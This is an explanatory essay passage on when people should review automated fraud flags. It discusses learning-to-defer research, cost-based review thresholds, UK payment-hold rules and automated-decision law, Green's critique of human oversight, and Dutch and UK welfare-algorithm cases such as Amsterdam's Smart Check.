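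The exact 20% figure probably doesn't carry over to fraud, because about half of the simulated cases were true ones, whereas fraud is rare. Muric and Minton also applied the method to their own company's software for deciding whether two records refer to the same thing, a task similar to matching benefit records. They calculated that F1 would pass 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs, but they had no correct answers to check against and assumed that the software's probabilities were calibrated.

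They assumed that reviewers make no mistakes, so extra review could never make their results worse. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) drops this assumption in a model of security alerts, where analysts recognise 90% of real attacks. As the analysts' capacity rises from 12% of the alerts to all of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. The detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts now review every real attack and mistakenly dismiss some. People wrongly accused of fraud would probably welcome a similar trade-off, but victims of fraud might not.

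### Learning to defer

Two thresholds send a case to a person whenever the model is unsure, even if the person is likely to do worse. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a method called learning to defer, which takes account of the reviewer's mistakes as well as the model's. For each case, a router sets *s* to 0 if the model should decide and to 1 if a person should. Training adjusts the model and the router to make this total as small as possible over past cases:

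(1 − *s*) × the model's error + *s* × the reviewer's error

This differs from the older method of passing on every case where the model's confidence is low only because reviewers are more likely to err on some cases than on others. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that performs poorly at recognising an unpigmented form of skin cancer. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the model should make the prediction despite its low confidence. Similarly, a fraud model may have low confidence in its predictions about self-employed claimants because their income is irregular. If staff wrongly refuse such claimants even more often than the model would, sending their cases to staff does not help them.

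Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method a firmer mathematical basis. When all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer if the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Searching for that rule directly is computationally hard, so they devised a substitute training objective that leads to it, given enough data and a flexible enough model. They train the model and the router together, which lets the model specialize in cases that people handle badly.

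Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out a drawback of that specialisation in a fraud department: if reviewers are away, the model has to decide cases it was not built to handle. The researchers instead train the model separately, on all cases. A second model uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right about a given case, and a scheduling program then assigns each batch of cases so that nobody exceeds their capacity. The method needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is all that most fraud teams have.

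They tested it on applications for bank accounts, using synthetic data based on real applications and nine simulated analysts. In one scenario with their standard penalties for mistakes, the total penalty per 100 flagged applications was 4.6 units if the model decided alone, 4.0 if the cases were assigned at random, and 3.4 with the new method. The average reduction across all their scenarios was 8.4%. In the scenario with the fewest flags and the lowest penalty for false positives, the method did no better than random assignment.

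The simulated analysts are a weakness of this research. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud dataset built for testing such methods, contains the decisions of 50 simulated analysts because large collections of real reviewers' decisions are scarce and expensive to produce. A simulated analyst makes errors according to a formula, which a router can learn more easily than the habits of a person who has changed teams or had a bad week.

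A more elaborate router may not be worth the effort either. In the river study, Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first one's mistakes from six kinds of warning sign. It ranked mistakes slightly better than the first model's own confidence did, but its cost was 0.567 a day, compared with 0.416 for a simple rule based on confidence. Two simplified versions of learning to defer cost more than 1, the cost of having a perfect reviewer check every day. The elaborate router beat the simple rule on six of twelve other prediction models. A fraud team would do well to get calibrated scores first and then see whether it needs anything more.

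### When there are too few reviewers

The formula for the thresholds sets the cost of a review at 4 and assumes another review is always available. A real department may run out of review capacity. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) reports that when a team has one outstanding analyst, ordinary learning to defer sends that analyst every case. The cost of one more review also depends on how many cases are already waiting, and the routing rule in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for this.

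*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed alert threshold can work badly when there are too few analysts. It simulates Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, on which a bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If nobody has reviewed the payment by then, it goes through. With three analysts instead of six, the share of the fixed threshold's alerts that expired without review rose from 2% to 77%, and the share of victims' money stopped in time fell from 57% to 24%.

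A second rule sent fewer cases to review as the queue grew. With three analysts, it let only 12% of its alerts expire and stopped 40% of the money in time. Its overall losses were still about the same as the fixed rule's, and with six analysts they were clearly higher, so adapting to the queue helps mainly when staff are short. Better rotas were a cheaper way to reduce expired alerts. When the simulated bank spread its analysts' hours evenly over the day, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired. Matching the same hours to the times when alerts arrived cut this to 2%.

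On Pix, a shortage of reviewers hurts fraud victims, because unreviewed payments go through. If an agency suspends a benefit until someone has reviewed the flag, the same shortage hurts claimants instead. The cost formula doesn't determine who should bear that harm, so the deployer has to decide what happens to cases that nobody reviews.

Reviewers also get tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a router that counts how many cases a person has handled and sends more to the model as the person's accuracy declines. It outperformed routers that assume constant accuracy, though only with simulated people whose fatigue followed a set curve.

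Choosing which cases people review may change how accurately they judge them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 online participants to sort images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. When 90% of the images were smooth, participants classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% when the two kinds were equally common. They also did worse on non-smooth images when most of the images were non-smooth. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and so switched to the wrong answer after a long run of identical ones.

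If fraud reviewers behaved the same way, they would wrongly refuse more honest people when most of the people in their queue were honest. Sorting galaxies for a small fee is very different from deciding benefit claims, so the result may not carry over. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a reviewer's accuracy doesn't depend on which cases the machine sends, as both the two-threshold formula and most learning-to-defer methods do.

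### Confident mistakes

The main difficulty with the second view is that a model can be wrong about a case that doesn't look doubtful. Nothing in the airline data marks the parent who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin as a doubtful case. If 95% of parents with a record like hers really had moved abroad, a score of 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated, and the formula would put her above the upper threshold even with flawless reviewers.

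The main disagreement with the first view is that it relies on people to find facts the system lacks, while routing by doubt sends them cases where the facts the system has could support either judgement. Learning to defer can narrow this gap, since a router might learn from past reviews that staff often clear parents who fly from Belfast. But it can learn this only if staff have reviewed enough of those parents' cases, and a deployer that blocks these parents automatically will never collect that evidence.

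The scores can also stop being calibrated when circumstances change. Yu and colleagues moved their model from the river where they had trained it to ten other measuring stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, depending on the station. The simple confidence rule sent only 8% to 36% of days for review, so at the worst station at least 47% of all days must have been both wrong and unreviewed. A separate check for unfamiliar data flagged the new stations as different, but it sent every day for review. That is a sensible way to fail if there are enough reviewers, but this view aims to save reviewers' time.

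Mistaken automatic blocks are also hard to detect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* notes that the victim usually complains if the system approves a fraud, but nobody may ever learn whether a declined purchase was fraudulent. The selective-labels problem is therefore worst above the upper threshold, where the harm to honest people is also greatest. Deng would not block cases automatically on a high score alone, and keeps them with analysts until recent random audits support automatic blocking.

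### Whose costs count

The thresholds are only as fair as the error weights used to set them. In their standard scenarios, Alves and colleagues weighted the wrongful refusal of a bank account at 0.057 of a missed fraud, so one missed fraud counted as much as about 17 or 18 wrongful refusals. They derived this weight from a common target for fraud models, catching as much fraud as possible while flagging 5% of honest applicants, not from an estimate of what a refusal does to the applicant. In one of those scenarios, the simulated analysts wrongly refused 25 of every 100 flagged applications.

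Zeimarani and colleagues price harm to customers at R$50 plus 2% of the payment, so blocking someone's R$1,000 rent counts as R$70 of harm. When they multiplied this price by ten, the same rule still came out best with a good fraud model. The choice between rules may therefore be less sensitive to the price than one would fear, but the positions of the thresholds still depend on it.

Suppose the payment in the earlier example was for someone's rent, so the deployer prices wrongly blocking it at 400 instead of 40. With the same fallible reviewers, a review now costs 24 + 20*p*, and people should review cases with *p* between about 0.13 and 0.90, instead of between 0.037 and 0.436. A payment with a 60% chance of being fraudulent now goes to a reviewer instead of being blocked automatically, while one with a 10% chance is approved automatically instead of being reviewed, because a fallible reviewer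 might wrongly block it.

Supporters of the second view can therefore answer the charge that it ignores the person. They can set the thresholds for reviewing each case by how much harm a mistake would do, as well as by how likely the machine is to be wrong. Yu and colleagues vary the thresholds by the type of mistake. In their example, a missed warm day counts as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three, so a perfect reviewer should check a day that the model labels safe if there is more than a 1% chance that the label is wrong, and a day that it labels dangerous if the chance is more than 33%. A welfare agency could likewise treat wrongly suspending someone's only income as the more serious mistake. It would need to know something about the claimant's circumstances, and collecting that information would intrude on their privacy.

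Accounting for severity alone doesn't help the parent who scored 0.95, because that score is still above the threshold at a price of 400. A stricter version of the view would help, because it lets the machine approve payments but never refuse them. DWP uses this arrangement for advances. In the worked example, people would review every case with *p* above 0.037, including those the formula would block. Fraud is rare, so the extra work may be modest. The flags in the earlier example had an average chance of fraud of about 14%, and most were cases that people should see anyway.

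Even then, the machine decides who has to wait, and DWP's model picked out older applicants too often. The arrangement also works only if the payment can wait a day, which card payments and instant transfers often can't.

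## Third view: act at once and correct mistakes afterwards

The third view is that the deployer should let the system act as soon as it flags something, and people should correct its mistakes afterwards. Otherwise a thief, for example, can move stolen money on before anyone has opened the case. The system will stop some honest payments, but a bank can usually release them, and it often can't get stolen money back.

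### Why payments are the best case

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to complete instant transfers within ten seconds, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. No reviewer can read an account history or phone the customer in that time. If the bank lets the transfer go through while the case waits in a queue, the review comes too late to stop it.

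Payment fraud in the European Economic Area came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than in 2023, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on credit transfers. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of instant transfers in the countries with full data rose by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%. But the value of the fraud grew more slowly than the value of the payments, so the share of money lost to fraud fell.

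Thieves took £1.28 billion in the UK in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. They took £576 million of this by tricking account holders into sending the money themselves. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), written for the payments regulator, found that the banks that sent the money recovered only 16% of the value of scam claims that qualified for a refund.

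UK Finance also reports that banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud, where someone other than the account holder makes the payment. This is good evidence for acting at once, but outsiders can't easily check the figure, and the total for prevented fraud could include genuine purchases that customers gave up on.

British banks also have a financial reason to act early. Since October 2024, they have had to refund most victims of domestic scams, up to £85,000 per claim. Frontier Economics estimates that the value of these scams has since been about 21% lower than in 2023, and attributes the fall at least partly to the refund rule. The estimate can't show how much of the fall came from stopping payments sooner, and some fraud may have moved to international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover. The rule doesn't compensate customers when banks stop their genuine payments,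 so it may encourage banks to stop too many.

### Which actions can be undone

The case for acting first depends on being able to reverse the action, and some adverse actions are much easier to reverse than others. The table lists the easiest first.

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Extra identity check | The person passes the check | A short delay, or an abandoned purchase |
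| Short hold on a payment | The bank releases the money | A late fee or a missed deadline |
| Block on a payment or card | The bank lifts the block and the customer pays again | A lost sale, or rent that arrived late |
| Account closure | The bank reopens the account | Missed wages and bills, and a record that other banks may have seen |
| Benefit suspension | The agency restarts payments and pays what it owes | Debts, or an eviction |
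| Debt recovery | The agency cancels the debt and refunds the money | Months of hardship, and interest on loans taken out to pay |
| Fraud accusation | The accuser withdraws it and tells everyone who heard it | A lost job, or continuing suspicion |

The order is only approximate. Blocking someone's rent payment can do more damage than closing an account they never use, and an identity check can shut out a person who doesn't own a smartphone.

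The actions that are hardest to undo are mostly the ones that can wait. A transfer may become impossible to recover within seconds, whereas a benefit agency risks only the next instalment while it checks. In debt recovery, the money left long ago. An accusation doesn't stop any money from leaving, so nothing is lost by investigating first.

Adding recovery to the earlier cost calculation shows how much this matters. With *p* again as the chance of fraud, let *V* be the amount at stake, *r* the share the deployer could recover later, and *h* the harm that stopping the payment does to an honest person. If the only choice is between stopping the payment now and letting it go, stopping it costs less on average when

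*p* × *V*(1 − *r*) > (1 − *p*) × *h*, which means *p* > *h* / (*V*(1 − *r*) + *h*)

Take a £1,000 transfer and the 16% recovery rate, and suppose the other figures as follows:

- If a delay costs an honest customer £20, the bank should stop the transfer when *p* is above 20/860, or about 2%.
- If the transfer is a deposit on a flat and a delay would cost the customer £500, *p* has to be above 500/1,340, or about 37%.
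- If an agency is about to pay a £300 benefit instalment, could recover 80% of it later, and would do £500 of harm by withholding it, *p* has to be above 500/560, or about 89%.

The same reasoning that justifies stopping a transfer on a fairly weak suspicion therefore requires near-certainty before suspending a benefit. HMRC's 38% confirmation rate in the Child Benefit rollout was far below that.

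### Holding a payment for a few days

A hold is a compromise between the first view and the third. The bank acts at once, but only to keep the money where it is while someone contacts the customer.

British banks normally have to get a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the business day after they receive the order. Since 30 October 2024, an amendment to *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) has let them delay a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after receipt. If there are no public holidays, a suspicious order that arrives on a Thursday can wait until the end of the following Wednesday.

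The bank has to meet several conditions:

- By the end of the business day after receipt, it must have established reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.
- It must use the delay to contact the payer or another relevant person and work out whether to make the payment, and it must take no longer than it needs.
- By the end of the business day after receipt, it must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do, unless telling them would be unlawful.

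The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks, expects the suspicion to have an objective factual foundation, according to FIN's *FCA updates payments and e-money Approach Document*. A bank that could point only to a high risk score would probably have trouble showing one. It would do better to point to what raised the score, such as a first payment to an account opened last week. The FCA says banks don't have to use the power.

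A hold gives the bank time to talk to the customer. This matters because a scam payment can look normal, as the customer has logged in, passed the security checks and chosen the recipient. Some banks told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often have to talk to customers directly to interrupt a scam, which they call "breaking the spell". Written warnings may achieve less. UK Finance notes that people who believe in a fake investment are likely to pay despite them.

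The regulation covers only cases where the bank suspects that somebody else is deceiving the payer. The delay is meant to protect the payer, so she has good reason to answer the bank's call. When an agency suspends benefits, it suspects the claimant herself, and the delay protects only the agency's money. The success of payment holds is therefore weak support for suspending benefits.

Four business days can still be too long for someone buying a house. Frontier Economics found that fraud controls had added some friction, mainly to higher-risk payments. It found little evidence of wider harm and no clear sign that people were using the UK's instant-payment system less. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone with no other way to pay the rent will keep using the system even if the bank sometimes holds the payment by mistake.

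### What UK law now allows

The UK has moved its general law on automated decisions towards the third view. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 and has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations can now take most decisions that significantly affect people without meaningful human involvement, if they provide safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*).

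A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or affects them to a similar degree. Closing someone's only bank account would almost certainly count. A two-hour hold on an ordinary purchase probably wouldn't. When an organisation takes a significant decision about someone automatically, using personal data, it must have measures that:

- give the person information about the decision;
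- let them make representations about it;
- let them obtain human intervention;
- let them contest the decision.

All four can come after the decision has taken effect. The article that lists them sets no deadline, though ministers can make regulations about how and when organisations must provide them.

Two restrictions remain, and both could affect fraud detection. The first protects sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation can use such data in a fully automated significant decision only with explicit consent, or if a contract or the law provides a basis for the decision and there is a substantial public interest in using the data. A model that checks sickness-benefit claims could easily fall under this rule.

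The Act's other restriction concerns recognised legitimate interests, a new legal basis for using personal data that covers detecting and preventing crime. Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 come into force* explains that an organisation relying on this basis can skip the usual assessment of its interests against the individual's. But the Act forbids fully automated significant decisions that rely on it, even in part. A bank could use it to look for fraud, but to close accounts automatically it would need another basis for the data processing behind those decisions.

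Whether the safeguards apply still depends largely on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The Act says only that anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a legal commentary for employers, interprets the requirement as meaning that a human can influence the decision before it takes effect. If so, a bank can't avoid the safeguards by having someone look at a block the next morning.

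The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. Consultation closed on 29 May, and Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* gave summer 2026 as the expected date for a final version. In the accompanying impact assessment (2026), the ICO acknowledges evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

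### What a correction route needs

Acting first is defensible only if the deployer really does correct its mistakes. A legal right to contest a decision is a start, but a working route needs at least these four things:

- **A notice that gives the reason.** The person has to know what to disprove, and the rule on payment holds is a good model.
- **A person who can reverse the decision.** The customer must be able to reach this person without using the account or app that the bank has just blocked. An adviser who can only pass on a message doesn't count.
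- **A time limit.** Without one, a temporary suspension can last for months without anyone deciding that it should.
- **Repair of linked records.** Unblocking the account isn't enough if the flag has already gone elsewhere. UK Finance says its members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025. The deployer also has to correct its own records, or it may later train a model on the mistake as an example of fraud.

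British banks already run something similar for scam victims. They generally have five business days to settle a refund claim, or up to 35 if they need to investigate further. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that, of about 438,000 claims over 18 months, banks closed 82% within five business days and 98% within 35. Banks that can meet these deadlines on this scale could probably do the same for customers whose payments they stopped by mistake.

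Quick decisions can still be inconsistent. One consumer group told Frontier Economics about two cases with the same facts. One bank refunded the victim within five days, and another refused. Another organisation described a bank that reversed its decision when a different department looked at the case. The route therefore also needs an appeal to someone outside the organisation that made the decision, such as an ombudsman.

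### People who never appeal

Even a good correction route helps only those who use it. Appeal rates for wrongly flagged people are hard to find, but scam victims offer a rough comparison. According to survey figures cited by Frontier Economics, only half of them seek reimbursement, and only 24% of consumers know that the refund policy exists. Someone accused of fraud may be more frightened than a scam victim of the organisation they would have to complain to, although a person whose benefit has stopped also has a pressing reason to call.

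Suppose a bank automatically blocked all 5,795 flagged payments in the earlier example, 4,995 of which were honest. If half of the honest customers complained and the bank corrected every reported mistake, about 2,500 honest payments would stay blocked. If only 5% complained, about 4,745 would stay blocked. The bank would then know of only 250 mistakes, so it might believe that 4% of its blocks were wrong when the true figure was 86%.

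One answer is to reinstate people automatically. An agency could suspend a benefit for ten working days and then restart it unless an employee had recorded evidence that the claimant was ineligible. A claimant who was in hospital and never opened the letter would get her money without having to do anything. The agency would have to be required to have new evidence before suspending her again, since otherwise it could renew the suspension every ten days.

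The 2025 Act applies a version of this idea to law-enforcement bodies. They can withhold the usual safeguards from someone if providing them would, for example, prejudice an investigation. But they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, whether or not the person has asked. The UK hold rule gives the customer less protection, because the bank can still refuse the payment when the deadline ends the delay.

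Automatic reinstatement also releases guilty people's money whenever staff fall behind, much as unreviewed payments went through in the Pix simulation. An agency might accept that risk for one benefit instalment it could reclaim later, but a bank would be much less willing to accept it for a £50,000 transfer. Reinstatement after ten working days also doesn't repair the reputation of someone whose employer has heard a false accusation of fraud.

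## Fourth view: oversee the system's design and use, because case review comes too late

The first three views disagree about who should look at a flagged case, and when. The fourth view is that the most important decisions come earlier, when an organisation chooses what the system should look for, which records it should use and whether to use it at all. If those choices are bad, reviewers will spend their time on the wrong people, and being flagged can itself be harmful.

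In Amsterdam, for example, officials who doubt a welfare application can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. An official who then clears the applicant has made the right decision, but the applicant has already been through the investigation.

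### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automation, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all 41 are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most research suggests they can't, because people often accept bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice.

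He also thinks the task makes little sense. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one, especially if the staff can't see how the algorithm reached its answer.

This argument is convincing when the reviewer sees only what the model saw, but less so when the reviewer can phone the claimant, because a reviewer doesn't need to predict better than a model to find out that a parent took the bus home from Dublin. Green himself mentions a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose errors staff often managed to override.

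Green also argues that a promise of human review makes a faulty system look acceptable. This would hold even if reviewers were good at their job. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and that if it does change some, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

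Human review can also shift the blame for a system's errors onto the people who use it. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the system. The companies behind it blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

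DWP has also cited human review as reassurance. In a parliamentary answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, it said that bias checks on its fraud models had found nothing of concern and described caseworkers' decisions as an "additional safeguard". It later found that its advances model referred older applicants too often. GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions* also mentions revelations that a DWP fraud model had shown bias by disability and nationality.

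### Green's two-stage proposal

Green doesn't want to remove reviewers or ban every algorithm. He wants an agency to make its case before it uses one.

In the first stage, the agency writes a justification. It has to show that the use isn't one that would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was. Green's examples of unacceptable uses are facial recognition and predictive policing. The agency then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, predicts something the agency can measure properly, and is open to outside examination. The more a mistake would hurt someone, the stronger the evidence has to be.

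| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm involved only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm involved only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit |

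It takes little discretion to decide whether a parent has been abroad for longer than the rules allow, but HMRC's travel matching was often wrong, so people should make most of those decisions. Deciding whether a claimant meant to deceive the agency takes much more discretion, so people should make most of those decisions too, even if the agency has an excellent model.

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency also has to test them together. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. After launch, the agency should keep measuring how staff use it, for example by checking whether their overrides differ by race. He found no policy that required such a test before launch.

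In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and can't use the algorithm until the public, or a body accountable to the public, approves it. Green models this stage partly on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under it, city departments must report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the City Council discusses the report in public before voting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, and explains how the final rule responds to them.

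The proposal suits a welfare agency better than a bank. The public doesn't elect a bank's directors, so a regulator would probably have to take the council's role. Green also wants the source code and training data to be public, which would help fraudsters adapt to the system. One compromise would be to publish the error rates and show the code only to the body that approves the system.

### What one file cannot show

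Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications, shows why Green wants so much evidence in advance. The city meant it to replace the caseworker who decided which applications to send to investigators. The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of recorded addresses. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a score above 0.56 marked an application as "investigation-worthy". The city chose a model type that let staff see how each feature affected the score.

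It also planned plenty of human review. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's entry for the model, describes one employee who checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, another who investigated it, and a third who made the decision. Staff received training and written instructions on automation bias. But even a very careful employee could not have found certain faults by reading one file:

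- **The target.** The model learned from earlier investigations, and the city admitted that labelling them had involved subjective judgement. Any single label could look reasonable.
- **The data.** More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Nothing in an applicant's file reveals this mismatch.
- **The features.** It may be sensible to ask someone about their four recorded addresses. Only a comparison of many applicants could show whether the question falls mostly on migrants.
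- **The threshold.** A file with a score of 0.58 looks the same whether the right threshold is 0.56 or 0.70.

The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. By a rough calculation, someone would need about 1,300 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size at the usual 5% significance level. An employee who read ten applications a day would take about a year to get through them, and would also have to keep a tally by nationality and know which flags were wrong.

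DWP's employees have even less chance of noticing the age pattern in the advances model, because they don't know which requests it referred.

Reviewers' experience can still help. Someone who clears twenty flagged people in a row may well suspect that something is wrong with the system. The organisation can follow up on that suspicion only if it records overrides and assigns someone to examine them.

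### How Amsterdam tested Smart Check and dropped it

Amsterdam had to define what counted as a fair model, and the result depended on the measure used. These are Lighthouse's figures for the original version.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
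| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally.

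It could not have equalised everything. Let *p* be the share of a group that needs investigating, *w* the share of its flags that are wrong, and *t* the share of its cases needing investigation that the model finds. The chance that someone who needs no investigation gets flagged is then

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *w* / (1 − *w*) × *t*

The figures in the table imply that *p* was about 0.47 for Dutch applicants and 0.60 for non-Dutch applicants, which makes the first factor about 0.89 and 1.48 respectively. If *w* and *t* were the same for both groups, non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation would still be about 1.67 times as likely to be flagged. Only a model that never wrongly flagged anyone would avoid this disparity. The values of *p* come from investigators' judgements, so they may also reflect bias in the investigations. Someone had to choose which kind of unfairness to reduce, and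 a reviewer looking at a single application had no part in that choice.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

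To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to those from applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those from applicants with a Western one. It did the opposite for applications that hadn't needed investigation. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that needed scrutiny. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for it.

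In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The pilot measured whether the model selected people without bias and did so better than caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports found that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and that Dutch applicants fared worse than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, and they turned up problems about as often as before.

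The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The performance claim is hard to assess because, according to Lighthouse, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving nothing to compare it with over the same period.

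The city's caution about bias seems justified, since 1,600 applications are well short of the 2,600 in the rough calculation. If wrong flags were about as common as in the earlier test, the gap between women and men could have been due to chance. Lighthouse suspects that the threshold was too low, which the city could have fixed. It is harder to explain why the model wrongly flagged different groups than before.

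Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't be sure that the model didn't discriminate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted to keep testing for about another year. The city council agreed with the alderman the following April.

The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, had called in March 2022 for the project to stop. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other variables, but it carried on with the approval of the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, the consultancy Deloitte and the city's own data protection officer. City councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. Amsterdam had gathered much of the evidence Green would ask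 for, but left the democratic decision until the end.

The city estimates that it spent about €535,000. It then returned to selection by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased. Stopping was defensible, but the old process would probably have failed the same fairness test. Green recommends leaving decisions to people by default when an algorithm isn't trustworthy, and a city that follows that advice should also measure its caseworkers' mistakes.

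### Rotterdam, childcare benefits and SyRI

Rotterdam used a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate. The data ranged from addresses to hobbies and mental health history, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. The city paused the model in 2021, according to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center, after external auditors found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data could bias the results.

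Reporters from Lighthouse and WIRED later reconstructed the model and found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The city told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Officials had been choosing whom to investigate, but their involvement hadn't led anyone to run that test.

The childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. The number of accusations and the parents' backgrounds pointed to a problem with the whole operation, though any one accusation might have looked like an ordinary dispute over paperwork.

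SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) was a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the ruling had limited immediate effects because it depended on the circumstances of the case. Still, the court could strike down the legal basis for the whole system, which no reviewer of individual cases could have done.

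Researchers have independently evaluated comparatively few of the systems that public bodies use, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which examines five years of decisions at a public employment agency.

### How wording decides what gets oversight

Parliament or a council can oversee a system only if it knows the system exists, and that can depend on how an agency describes it. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023. He also asked how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and for a breakdown of the results by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. DWP replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it didn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave none of the figures.

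Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to identify Universal Credit claims for review. DWP said staff would make all the decisions.
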